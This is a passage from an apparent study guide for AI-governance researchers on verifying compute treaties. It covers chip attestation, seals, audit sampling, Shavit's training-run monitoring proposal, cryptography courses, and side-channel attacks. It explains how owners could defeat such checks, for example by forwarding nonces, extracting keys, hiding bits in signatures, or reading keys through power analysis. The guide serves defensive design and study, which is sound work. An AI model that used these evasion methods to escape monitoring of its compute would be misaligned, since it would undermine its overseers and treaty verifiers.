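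South African utilities also check their meters against a feeder meter, which records the electricity going to perhaps 30 houses. The utility compares this reading with the credit it has sold to those houses. Anderson found the difference too noisy to be useful for much more than finding leads and checking the accounts. The same would probably be true of a data centre. At a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s, a 5% error in comparing power use with the chips' reports could hide about 500 chips.

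Postage meters are a good model for the offline licensing of AI chips. Many postage meters keep two registers: the total value they have ever dispensed (*A*) and the credit that remains (*D*). The two must always satisfy

*A* + *D* = *T*,

where *T* is the total credit that the post office has ever sold for that meter. If the sum is wrong, the meter locks until an inspector opens it. In one early system the recharge code also depended on the register, so a company that lied about its usage got a code that didn't work. A licensed chip could count operations in the same way. But when the US Postal Service commissioned a threat analysis, the big problem turned out to be bulk mailers who bribed postal workers to let in truckloads of unpaid mail. No register on a meter can detect mail that never went through one, and no counter on a licensed chip can detect work on a chip outside the scheme.

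A verification system can also report too little. An experienced inspector could often see that something was wrong with a paper tachograph chart, and could sometimes reconstruct a truck's route from it. Digital tachographs replaced the chart's trace with a yes-or-no record of infringements. AI governance proposals often aim for a similarly minimal answer, because developers want verification to reveal as little as possible about their work. This protects secrets, but it also removes the details that could make an inspector suspicious.

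Britain's most effective fix was a change in the law. Foreign drivers often ignored court summonses, so in 2018 Britain let officers fine drivers on the spot for past offences visible in their records. The number of fines rose almost tenfold, though this doesn't prove that drivers became more honest. A treaty has no equivalent of these officers, so its designers have to decide in advance what will happen after a suspicious count.

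The percentages won't carry over to AI. A state can afford a chip laboratory that a haulage company can't, so attacks on hardware may well matter more in a treaty. The case is still a good reason to look at the operator, the sensor and the mechanic before spending much time on the cipher.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

Rival states also have to worry about who built the measuring device. *Nuclear Command and Control* covers a seismometer that would sit inside the other country's test site to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Engineers put it in a steel tube, lowered it into a borehole and filled the hole with concrete. Any attempt to dig it out would probably disturb it enough to show up in its data.

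The sensor signed its data, but a country that regretted a signed reading could claim that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it. So the sensor had to generate its key inside the package, after both sides had sealed it. A governance researcher can similarly ask who could have had a copy of an AI chip's key before the chip reached the data centre. If the manufacturer could have had one, a state caught cheating can claim that the evidence was forged.

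To guard against hidden functions, the designers considered "cut and choose". One side builds several devices, and the other picks some to take apart and uses the rest. If a fraction *f* of the devices is rigged and the inspectors dismantle *k* of them at random, they have a chance of about

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

of finding at least one. With 1% of a large batch rigged, dismantling 50 devices gives a 39% chance and dismantling 300 gives 95%. This assumes that an inspector who opens a rigged device will recognise it. That is plausible for a seismometer. For an AI chip, Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem.

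An engineer can supply the 95% figure, but whether it is enough is partly a political matter, because governments have to decide what risk they will accept. *The politics of verification*, a chapter on arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, treats "adequacy" and "trust" as essentially political or subjective ideas that groups with different interests will interpret differently.

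The prover may need protection from the verifier too. Under President Carter, the United States proposed to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them all in a first strike. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile, so that the Soviet Union could count the missiles without locating them. Each sensor was to send a single signed bit. Ten extra bits would have been enough to identify the silo, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

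Cryptographers found that a signature can carry those ten bits. Anderson's example is the Digital Signature Algorithm, which uses a fresh random number for every signature. The signer and an accomplice agree on ten positions in the signature, and the signer tries random numbers until the right bits appear there, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The signature is still valid but contains a hidden message. The remedy is a signature scheme that leaves the signer no random choice. Anyone who proposes that a foreign device should sign reports from inside a data centre ought to say which kind of scheme the device would use.

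The two countries never used this system. Under a later missile treaty, the Russians could name 20 silos, which the Americans would uncover for observation by satellite. This method needed no cryptography.

### Seals and the people who inspect them

A seal is only useful if someone notices that it is broken. *Security Printing and Seals* describes a 2006 experiment in which Sonia Trujillo used simple methods to tamper with nine of thirty food and drug products. Trujillo asked 71 experts in tamper detection to pick the three suspicious products out of ten, and they did no better than chance. The experts were asked to spend four seconds on each product, although most took much longer. Treaty inspectors would have more time and better equipment, but anyone who claims that tampering with a chip would be "evident" should say who would look, how often and with what equipment.

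Security printers distinguish three kinds of inspection: a glance by an untrained person, a field check by a trained person with portable equipment, and an examination in the manufacturer's laboratory. Forgeries usually pass the glance and almost never pass a well-designed laboratory examination, so forgers and designers compete mostly over the field check. Verification of AI chips depends heavily on whether inspectors may take a sample to a laboratory. A host state worried about its secrets will probably refuse, and inspectors will then have to rely on what they can see on site.

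Seals can also break without tampering. The seals on truck speed limiters often break when someone steam-cleans the engine, so a broken seal alone is not enough to prosecute a driver. If 1% of the seals on 10,000 AI chips broke innocently each year, inspectors would find about 100 broken seals and could miss a few real cases of tampering among them.

Inspectors may also pretend to have done their rounds. One answer is a seal with a small processor that displays a new code every minute or so and erases its key if someone tampers with it. An inspector who comes back without a valid code has either found a problem or skipped the seal. Anderson also lists questions for judging any seal, including who else can buy the materials, whether a capable person has seriously tried to defeat it, and whether the person who applies it might be careless or corrupt. The hardest cases are when the opponent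 applies the seal, as a data-centre operator might.

### What "tamper-resistant" covers

In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson describes how he and his students spent about five years attacking the IBM 4758, a security processor for banks. It was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard at the time. They never found a way through the hardware, but they showed that a programmer could obtain secret keys and customers' PINs by sending a series of permitted commands to the processor's banking software. A proposal that relies on a chip's security certificate should therefore say whether the certificate also covers the software.

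A claim that a device is "certified tamper-resistant" should also give the certification level, because the phrase alone doesn't tell readers which level the device reached. Manufacturers could reach level 3 by covering the circuit in epoxy resin, which an attacker could sometimes scrape off with a knife. Very few products reached level 4.

Attacks also get cheaper and better. IBM's engineers had sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, but by 2020 outsiders could rent a machine that cuts and rewires chips with a beam of ions for about $100 an hour. In 2008 Anderson estimated that breaking a good smartcard might take a year and over a million dollars, and might still fail. In the third edition he expected the cost of cloning one to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps less. These are an expert's estimates for small, cheap chips, not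 AI chips, but they suggest that a treaty meant to last 20 years should not depend on attacks costing as much as they do today.

Anderson advises engineers to get used to building systems from chips whose keys an attacker can extract with some effort. The damage from extracting one key then depends on how widely that key is used. Pay-TV cards often shared a single key, so pirates who broke one card could sell any number of copies, while breaking a bank card exposes one account. For the same reason, a verification scheme for AI chips would need a separate key in each chip.

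### Who tests the system, and who pays

Governments and banks often rely on certificates from independent laboratories. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory. As a result, according to *Assurance and Sustainability*, manufacturers looked for the most lenient laboratory, and customers used the certificate to show that they had not been negligent. A state that buys certified equipment for monitoring a treaty should find out who chose the laboratory.

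Anderson considers friendly reviews essentially useless compared with reviews by people seriously trying to break the system. For nuclear command systems, Sandia National Laboratories and the National Security Agency competed to find flaws in each other's designs. Rival states would easily find motivated reviewers, but each state might prefer to keep any flaw it found secret and use it.

A defender can't secure a system with many flaws just by testing it for longer than an attacker does. Suppose a system has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours finds about 10 flaws. A defender who tests for 100 million hours finds about 100,000, a tenth of the total. Each flaw the attacker found has a 10% chance of being one the defender also found, and the chance that the defender found all ten is one in ten billion. Anderson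 points out that real flaws are related, so one fix can remove many of them. Simpler devices also have fewer flaws, which favours proposals that use a small, single-purpose monitor over those that trust all the software on an AI server.

### Other books, and what is missing

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) is a more formal alternative from the US standards agency. It sets out principles, activities and tasks for securing any kind of system throughout its life, and NIST intended it partly as a basis for courses and professional certifications. It suits someone who has to write the security requirements for a verification system, while Anderson's cases are better preparation for finding flaws in a system someone else designed. For more on treaties, Anderson recommends Gus Simmons's account of the seismic sensors. Simmons used to lead Sandia's work on cryptography.

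The third edition came out before NVIDIA sold a GPU with a trusted execution environment. *Tamper Resistance* mentions the protected areas on ordinary processors, such as Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone, but readers interested in attestation on AI chips need newer work, such as the surveys by Ansari and by O'Gara and colleagues. The older cases are still useful for AI chips, because the same questions about keys, maintenance and permitted commands apply to a signed report from a GPU.

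### Writing the threat model first

The chapters on metering and seals end with open research problems and have no exercises with answers. Readers can make their own exercises, because Anderson often describes a system first and then starts a new section called "What goes wrong". A reader can stop before that section and write a threat model, noting which part of the system each attacker would target and what the attack would cost. For the tachograph, the reader can also guess what share of convictions each kind of fraud accounts for. The reader can then read Anderson's section and note what the threat model missed.

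Someone who reads straight through will find the swap at Penrith obvious, because Anderson has just explained it. They will be able to define procedural fraud, but they won't know whether they would have thought of it themselves. A reader who listed possible attacks before reading the explanation, and left this one out, learns that they missed this kind of attack and can look for it in the next proposal.

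Anderson did this exercise professionally in 1998, when the UK Department of Transport hired him to work out what would go wrong with the planned digital tachograph. He talked to police officers, vehicle inspectors, manufacturers and accident investigators. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (Anderson, 1998) concluded that the new system would be extremely vulnerable. Its main objection was that going digital would do little about the procedural frauds behind 70% of convictions. In 2007, Anderson reviewed his forecast and judged it mostly right, although there had been some unexpected developments. This was his own assessment, and he had far more information than a textbook reader has. Beginners will probably do worse, especially on frauds that depend on knowing how a haulage company or a data centre operates daily.

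## How much cryptography is needed, and how can it be learned?

Truck drivers cheated the digital tachograph without breaking its cipher, and someone cheating a verification scheme for AI chips would probably bypass the cryptography too. A governance researcher can therefore skip most of how ciphers work internally, but needs to know exactly what each cryptographic tool guarantees and under what conditions, because it is easy to rely on a tool for something it doesn't do. Verification proposals rely mainly on four tools.

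| Tool | Input | Output | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash commitment | A file and a random number | A short fingerprint, which the prover hands over at once | The prover cannot swap the file later (binding), and the fingerprint does not reveal it (hiding) |
| Digital signature | A message and a secret key | A signature that anyone can check with the matching public key | Someone who had the secret key signed exactly this message |
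| Attestation | The verifier's random number and the device's record of its software | A signed report with certificates | A key that the manufacturer certified signed this record after the verifier sent the number |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A public statement and the secret data that make it true | A proof | A false statement almost never passes, and the verifier learns nothing beyond the statement's truth |

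### Commitments and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Anyone can compute it, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same result. To commit to a file *x*, the prover picks a long random number *r* and sends

*c* = *H*(*r*, *x*).

Later the prover reveals *r* and *x*, and the verifier recomputes the hash. The commitment is binding because a different file would give a different hash.

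Hiding a guessable value depends on the random value *r*. Suppose a company commits to the number of chips it owns by sending a plain hash of that number. An inspector can hash every number from one to a million in about a second and find the match. With a random 256-bit *r* in the hash, there are far too many possibilities to try. A plain hash hides the weights of an unpublished model well enough because nobody can guess them, but it would still let an inspector recognise a model that is already public.

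A commitment stops a developer from changing the file after learning what the inspector will check, so the developer has to commit before the inspector asks. It doesn't show that the file is true, because a developer can commit to an invented training record.

A signature scheme has a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. The usual definition of security requires that an attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages they like still cannot sign a new one. This assumes that the attacker doesn't have the secret key, but in AI governance that key often sits inside a chip that belongs to the party suspected of cheating. A signature also doesn't show when it was made, unless the message contains something that did not exist earlier.

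### Attestation, message by message

Attestation supplies that something in the first message.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device looks up its measurement, the chained hashes of its software. It usually recorded these at start-up, before the nonce arrived.
3. The device puts the nonce, the measurement and some settings, such as whether debugging is on, into a report. It signs the report with a key that should never leave the chip.
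4. The device sends back the report, the signature and a chain of certificates. The first certificate is a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. The next one vouches for the key that signed the first, and so on up to the manufacturer's root key.
5. The verifier, who already has a trusted copy of the root public key, checks each certificate, the signature, the nonce and the settings. Finally, the verifier compares the measurement with a list of acceptable ones.

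The easiest way to understand the last step is to leave out one check at a time.

| Check left out | What the device's owner can do |
| --- | --- |
| Certificate chain | Invent a key on a laptop and sign any report with it |
| List of withdrawn certificates | Keep using a key that someone is known to have extracted |
| Signature | Edit the measurement on its way to the verifier |
| Nonce | Send a genuine report from last month |
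| Debug setting | Change the program while it runs |
| Measurement | Run any software at all, and report it accurately |

A report that passes every check still has limits. It describes the software that loaded, so the measurement stays the same if a bug lets the owner take over the program later. The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so somebody the verifier trusts has to have read the code behind every entry on the list. The report also doesn't show which machine produced it. An owner can do forbidden work on one machine and forward the verifier's nonce to a second machine running approved software, which will return a genuine report. An owner with physical access may also be able to extract the key, as later sections discuss.

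### Zero-knowledge proofs

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol from 1989 is short enough to follow in full. The numbers *g* and *y* = *gˣ* are public, but nobody can feasibly work out *x* from them. The prover wants to show that they know *x* without revealing it.

1. The prover picks a random *r* and sends *t* = *gʳ*.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *c*.
3. The prover answers with *s* = *r* + *cx*.
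4. The verifier accepts if *gˢ* = *t* · *yᶜ*.

An honest prover always passes, because *g* to the power *r* + *cx* equals *gʳ* times (*gˣ*)*ᶜ*. This property is completeness.

Soundness means that a cheating prover almost always fails. Suppose a prover could answer two different challenges, *c* and *c*′, after sending the same *t*. Subtracting the two answers gives *s* − *s*′ = (*c* − *c*′)*x*, from which anyone can calculate *x*. So a prover who doesn't know *x* can prepare for at most one challenge, and succeeds only if the verifier picks it.

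The protocol is zero-knowledge because anyone can fake a record of it without knowing *x*, by choosing *s* and *c* first and then calculating *t* = *gˢ* / *yᶜ*. If the verifier chooses *c* at random, the fake looks the same as a record of a real conversation, so a real record can't contain any information about *x*. The fake wouldn't convince a live verifier, who insists on seeing *t* before choosing *c*, so the security depends on the order of the messages, as it does with commitments.

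### The arithmetic of a random audit

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing power to produce for large computations, so most proposals for checking a training run use spot checks. As in proof-of-learning, the verifier re-runs a few segments of training between saved copies of the model. In these proposals, the developer first commits to every segment, and the verifier then picks *k* of them at random.

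The formula for dismantling suspicious seismometers applies here too. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

With *f* = 1%, 300 checks again give about 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* checks. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so 300 checks work as well for a run of a million segments as for a run of 100,000. For the run of 100,000, the verifier would repeat only 0.3% of the training.

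The developer can also replace 100,000 separate commitments with a single hash by building a Merkle tree. It hashes the segments in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. To open one segment, the developer reveals that segment and 17 hashes, one for each round of pairing, because 2¹⁷ (131,072) is the first power of two above 100,000.

The formula is correct, but it relies on several assumptions that a proposal may not mention:

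- **The prover can't predict the sample.** If the developer knows which 300 segments the verifier will pick, it makes those 300 true.
- **The prover committed before the verifier chose.** Otherwise the developer can repair a false segment once the verifier asks for it.
- **A check always recognises a false segment.** Two honest runs of the same training differ slightly because of noise in the hardware, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and a cheat can hide in them. If each check recognises a false segment only half the time, 300 checks catch the cheat with 78% probability.
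- **The cheat needs many false segments.** If 20 segments out of 100,000 are enough to teach a model something forbidden, 300 checks have only about a 6% chance of finding one.
- **The list of segments is complete.** A second training run that the developer never declared has no segments in the sample.
- **The first saved copy is honest.** A developer can train a model secretly, call the result a random starting point and continue from there. Every declared segment would then be true.

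Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) concede the fourth point in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, and say that a check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a change to a few pieces of data. To address the last point, a verifier can require the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed by a known method, because the developer can't find a short seed that produces an already trained model.

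A 5% chance of escaping detection may be too high for a treaty, depending on the prover. Much of this literature assumes a "covert adversary", which wants to cheat but only if it can still appear to comply. A 95% risk of exposure would deter that prover, but not one that no longer cares about being caught.

### Shavit's plan for catching a large training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines most of these tools in one proposal. Firmware on each AI chip would hash the model weights in the chip's memory at random times and log the result. The times have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in different weights just before each one. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and saved copies of the model. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could then demand the transcript of the run that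 produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that inspectors know which chips exist.

Attestation would show that a chip runs the right firmware. Shavit didn't think this was enough against a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access, so he added physical inspections of a random sample of chips. Most attacks on the hardware damage the chip, which an inspector could look for.

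The audit formula, applied to chips, gives the number of inspections. The figures below are for an owner with 100,000 chips and for a 90% chance of catching the run.

| Size of the forbidden run, in operations | H100s needed to do it in a year | Chips to inspect per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

The middle row is easy to reproduce. The forbidden run uses 314 of the 100,000 chips, or 0.31%. Each chip logs a hash every ten days on average, so the chance that it logs at least one in a 30-day inspection period is 1 − *e*⁻³, or 95%. Multiplying the two gives *f* ≈ 0.30%, and 1 − (1 − 0.0030)⁷⁷¹ is about 90%.

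A larger run is much easier to catch because it uses more chips. But the calculation assumes that the run continues to twice the legal limit. A hash that a chip logged before the run reached the limit is not evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to one run, perhaps on their government's orders. Shavit addressed this by treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

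Two gaps in the proposal are more serious than the number of inspectors. First, AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which chips were training a model. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them. Second, the proposal needs a reliable test of whether the training described in a transcript produced the weights on a chip. Shavit defined this problem but didn't solve it, and researchers had already fooled the closest existing method, proof-of-learning.

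Choi and colleagues took up part of the problem a few months later. They noticed that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen, and that the effect fades. A verifier can therefore test each saved copy of the model on the data the developer claims to have used just before saving it. If the copy doesn't do unusually well on that data, the claim is suspect. This test takes little enough computation to run on every segment, and in experiments with small language models it detected even fairly small omissions. The whole toolkit can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original training, but Choi and colleagues don't claim that it is provably robust, and the verifier must be allowed to see the developer's data and weights.

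### Where proofs of training stand

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to show anyone the data. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, and progress since 2023 has been uneven. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because training is long and often randomised, and each step depends on the one before.

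The earliest practical systems handled only very simple models. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. That is useful to a bank that has to justify its credit scores, but decision trees are very different from language models.

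The most practical work on language models avoids proving the training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, and real audits would take longer because they involve many texts.

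The acronym stands for "proof of training", but the protocol proves what score a finished model achieved, so working out what it proves is a good test for a reader. The proof doesn't show what data the developer used or how much computation the training took, so it can't be used to check compliance with a treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. Liang and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't cover the training steps. The proof could help a regulator who wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests, if somebody also checks that the committed model is the one the company sells.

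Checking a proof can take much less computation than repeating the work because of a trick that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. If a prover claims that the matrices *A* and *B* multiply to *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. When *C* is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random vector. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, one round takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion.

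The test seems well suited to AI training, where most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, but it needs exact numbers and AI chips round theirs. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a statement about a copy of the model with whole-number weights, which isn't quite the model the developer trained. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to build proofs that tolerate rounding.

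### Which books, and which chapters

Five textbooks cover this ground at different levels. The last two are free online.

| Book | Level | Exercises | Most useful for verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aumasson, *Serious Cryptography* (second edition, 2024) | Programmers, some maths | None | Randomness, hashing, and what goes wrong with each tool |
| Wong, *Real-World Cryptography* (2021) | Programmers, little maths | A few short ones, with answers | Signatures, certificates and hardware |
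| Katz and Lindell, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (third edition, 2020) | Advanced undergraduates who can read proofs | Many | Exact definitions of security |
| Boneh and Shoup, *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (draft, 2023) | Graduate students | Many, often hard | Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs in depth |
| Thaler, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022) | Graduate students | Some | How proofs about large computations work |

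David Wong's book is the best place for most governance researchers to start. They can follow nearly every step of a typical proposal after reading the chapters on hash functions, on signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, and on hardware, plus the part on certificates in the chapter on secure transport. The main reason to prefer this book is the hardware chapter, which discusses what happens when the attacker is holding the device. Cryptography textbooks usually assume that the secret key stays secret.

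Jean-Philippe Aumasson's book goes into more detail on how the algorithms work. Its chapters end with a section on how things can go wrong so, as with Anderson's textbook, a reader can list possible failures before reading that section.

Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell's book is slower to read. A governance researcher will benefit most from its definitions, which always specify what the attacker can see and do, and what counts as a break. Someone who has worked through the definition of a secure signature will notice when a proposal describes a report as "unforgeable" without specifying who might try to forge it. In many of the exercises, the reader has to either prove a slightly altered scheme secure or break it. A reviewer of a verification proposal has the same task, with a much messier scheme. The chapters on hash functions and signatures are the most useful for a policy researcher,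 who can skip most of the number theory.

Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup's draft best suits people who expect to design protocols. Justin Thaler's book is the one to use for assessing a claim about proofs of training, and Liang and colleagues cite it for the type of commitment they use. Anyone who remembers some linear algebra can follow the book's introduction and its chapter on randomness, which explains Freivalds's test. The later chapters require more background, and a researcher who needs that material should probably ask a specialist instead.

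### Learning from errors on Cryptopals and CryptoHack

Readers can agree with all of a textbook's warnings about errors and still miss those errors in a proposal. Learners can practice exploiting the errors themselves on two free websites.

Cryptopals has eight sets of programming challenges, and most of them ask the learner to break something that looks reasonable. It offers little explanation and no official solutions, and the learner can use any programming language. Several of the errors could easily appear in a verification scheme:

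- **Encryption without protection against changes.** The learner alters an encrypted message without being able to read it, and the altered message still decrypts to something useful. A proposal that says "the chip encrypts its report, so the owner cannot change it" makes this mistake.
- **A homemade signature.** Some designers hash a secret key followed by the message. With SHA-256, an attacker who sees the result can add text to the end of the message and calculate the new hash without the key. A chip owner could use this to add entries to a log.
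- **Predictable random numbers.** The learner watches 624 outputs of a common random-number generator and then predicts all the later ones. If an inspector drew audit samples with this generator and published them, the prover could work out the next sample.
- **A random number used twice.** If a device signs two messages with the same secret random number, anyone can calculate its key. The algebra is nearly the same as for soundness in Schnorr's protocol. Sony made this mistake in the PlayStation 3, and hackers announced in 2010 that they could recover its signing key.
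- **A careless check.** The learner forges an RSA signature without the key, because the verifier's program ignores part of the data. The last step of attestation is also a program that somebody has to write.

CryptoHack is gentler. It runs partly in the browser, explains the background before many challenges and arranges some of them into courses. It also has a section on zero-knowledge proofs, where one task is to extract a secret from a prover who reuses a random number. Learners should be able to write simple Python for either site.

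These exercises build judgment better than definitions do, because the learner has to find the one assumption that fails. But the learner already knows that the scheme is broken, and often roughly where. Neither site has a track on attestation. A learner can fill that gap by writing the five steps of attestation as a short program, then removing one check at a time and carrying out the attack this allows. With a standard library for signatures, this takes a weekend at most.

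### How printed security margins age

Textbooks and proposals that call a key of some length secure should date the claim, because longer keys are broken over time. RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, uses a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the secret key. From February 2020, the record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, recorded that Eric Lu factored one of 862 bits on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored one of 896 bits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

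Both used AI coding agents. Lu used Cognition's Devin, and Weis used Anthropic's Claude. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. Nobody needed a new mathematical idea. The security margin had depended partly on the skilled labour needed to rewrite the software, and that labour suddenly became cheap.

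The difficulty of larger keys follows roughly from a formula. For a number *N*, the best published method takes time proportional to

exp(1.92 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this estimate, an 896-bit key is about 2.6 times as hard to break as an 862-bit key, and a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard as an 896-bit key. A well-equipped company could break a 1,024-bit key. The current minimum of 2,048 bits is about 35 billion times as hard to break as 896 bits, so the September records don't threaten it.

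Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that DeepMind's agents had also cut the cost of an attack other than factoring: forging signatures for 1,024-bit keys. The agents' work again did not endanger 2,048-bit keys.

Age matters most at the top of a certificate chain. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, used a desktop computer to break a 512-bit root key that the Netscape browser had trusted in 1999. If an attacker broke a chip manufacturer's root key in the same way, they could certify any number of chips that don't exist, even if every real chip's own key were secure.

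In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of national security systems to move quickly to newer standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are among the most common signature methods, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. RSA with 3,072 bits remained acceptable as a stopgap, although the records above would have suggested that RSA was the next method in trouble. In 2005, the NSA had urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves (SMBlog, *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, 2026).

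A reader of a verification proposal should therefore find out which signature method the chips use and whether anyone can replace it. A chip may have its key and part of its start-up code fixed at the factory, and a treaty might rely on that chip for ten years, whereas a website can change its keys in an afternoon. Valsorda also points out that the NSA's list of methods to look for includes pairings, a technique behind many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs. Someone who breaks the mathematics behind such a proof may be able to prove false statements. The methods Valsorda quotes from the list don't include hash functions, so plain hash commitments look safer for now.

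Signatures also differ in how long they must resist forgery. For a location check, a fraction of a second is enough. But an inspector may need to rely on a signed log of a training run years later, when forging the signature could be easy. One remedy is to deposit a hash of the log with the verifier on the day the chip signs it.

The opposite mistake is to treat every new attack as a break. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind the newer standards. Its running time grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimated that even for the smallest standard keys the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The cryptographers advised continuing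 the move to the new standards and building systems in which any single method can be replaced quickly.

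## What do side-channel and fault-injection courses teach?

Courses on side channels and fault injection don't assume, as cryptography textbooks do, that a chip's signing key stays secret. They consider an attacker who has physical access to the chip and can measure or disturb it. A policy researcher who takes such a course will probably never attack an AI chip, but can learn what these attacks cost and which defences only make them more expensive.

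The easiest side channel to understand is time. No Starch Press' *Hardware Hacking Handbook* uses the example of a keypad that checks a PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. The attacker measures the delay between pressing the enter button and the error light coming on. If the first digit is right, the light comes on slightly later. So the attacker tries all ten values for the first digit, keeps the one with the longest delay, and moves on to the next digit. Finding a four-digit PIN this way takes at most 40 tries, compared with up to 10,000 by guessing the whole PIN at once.

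### Finding a key from a chip's power use

Correlation power analysis also finds a secret piece by piece, but it uses power consumption instead of timing. The usual target in courses is AES, the most common cipher for encrypting data, with a key of 128 bits, or 16 bytes. In *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, Nagpal (2024) calculates that trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion per second would take about a trillion times the age of the universe. A byte has only 256 possible values, so an attacker who could test each byte separately would need only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

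Normally nobody can test one byte separately, because the encrypted output depends on all 16. But early in the calculation, AES combines each byte of the input with one byte of the key and looks up the result in a fixed, public table. Many chips use slightly more power when they handle a value with more 1 bits. The attack exploits this:

1. Let the chip encrypt many known inputs, and record its power use each time. Each recording is a trace.
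2. Guess one byte of the key.
3. For each input, work out which value the chip would have looked up if the guess were right, and count its 1 bits.
4. Calculate the correlation between these counts and the measured power.
5. Do this for all 256 guesses and keep the one with the strongest correlation.
6. Repeat for the other 15 bytes, using the same traces.

The table below shows steps 3 and 4 for two guesses. The bit counts come from the real AES table, but the power readings are invented.

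| Input byte | 1 bits if the key byte is 43 | 1 bits if the key byte is 44 | Measured power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 39 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 40 | 6 | 5 | 16 |

For predictions *x* and measurements *y*, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

It is 0.98 for the guess 43 and 0.03 for the guess 44, so 43 is the better guess. Four traces are far too few in practice, because some of the other 254 guesses would fit them by chance.

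The attacker also doesn't know exactly when the chip does the lookup, so the program calculates the correlation at every point in the trace and looks for a peak. This is still a small job. *Power Analysis Part V* (Mooney, 2025), a Georgia Tech lecture, works through an example with 1,000 traces of 1,000 readings each, about 4 megabytes in total.

Mooney assumes that the attacker can feed the chip any input and see the output, and can measure its power consumption accurately. Someone attacking over the internet can often do neither. The owner of an AI chip can certainly measure its power consumption, and may also be able to choose its inputs.

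### How many traces an attack needs

The standard textbook, *Power Analysis Attacks* by Mangard, Oswald and Popp (2007), has a section on a rule of thumb for the number of traces. The rule is usually written as

*n* ≈ 28 / *r*²,

where *r* is the correlation that the right guess would show with unlimited traces.

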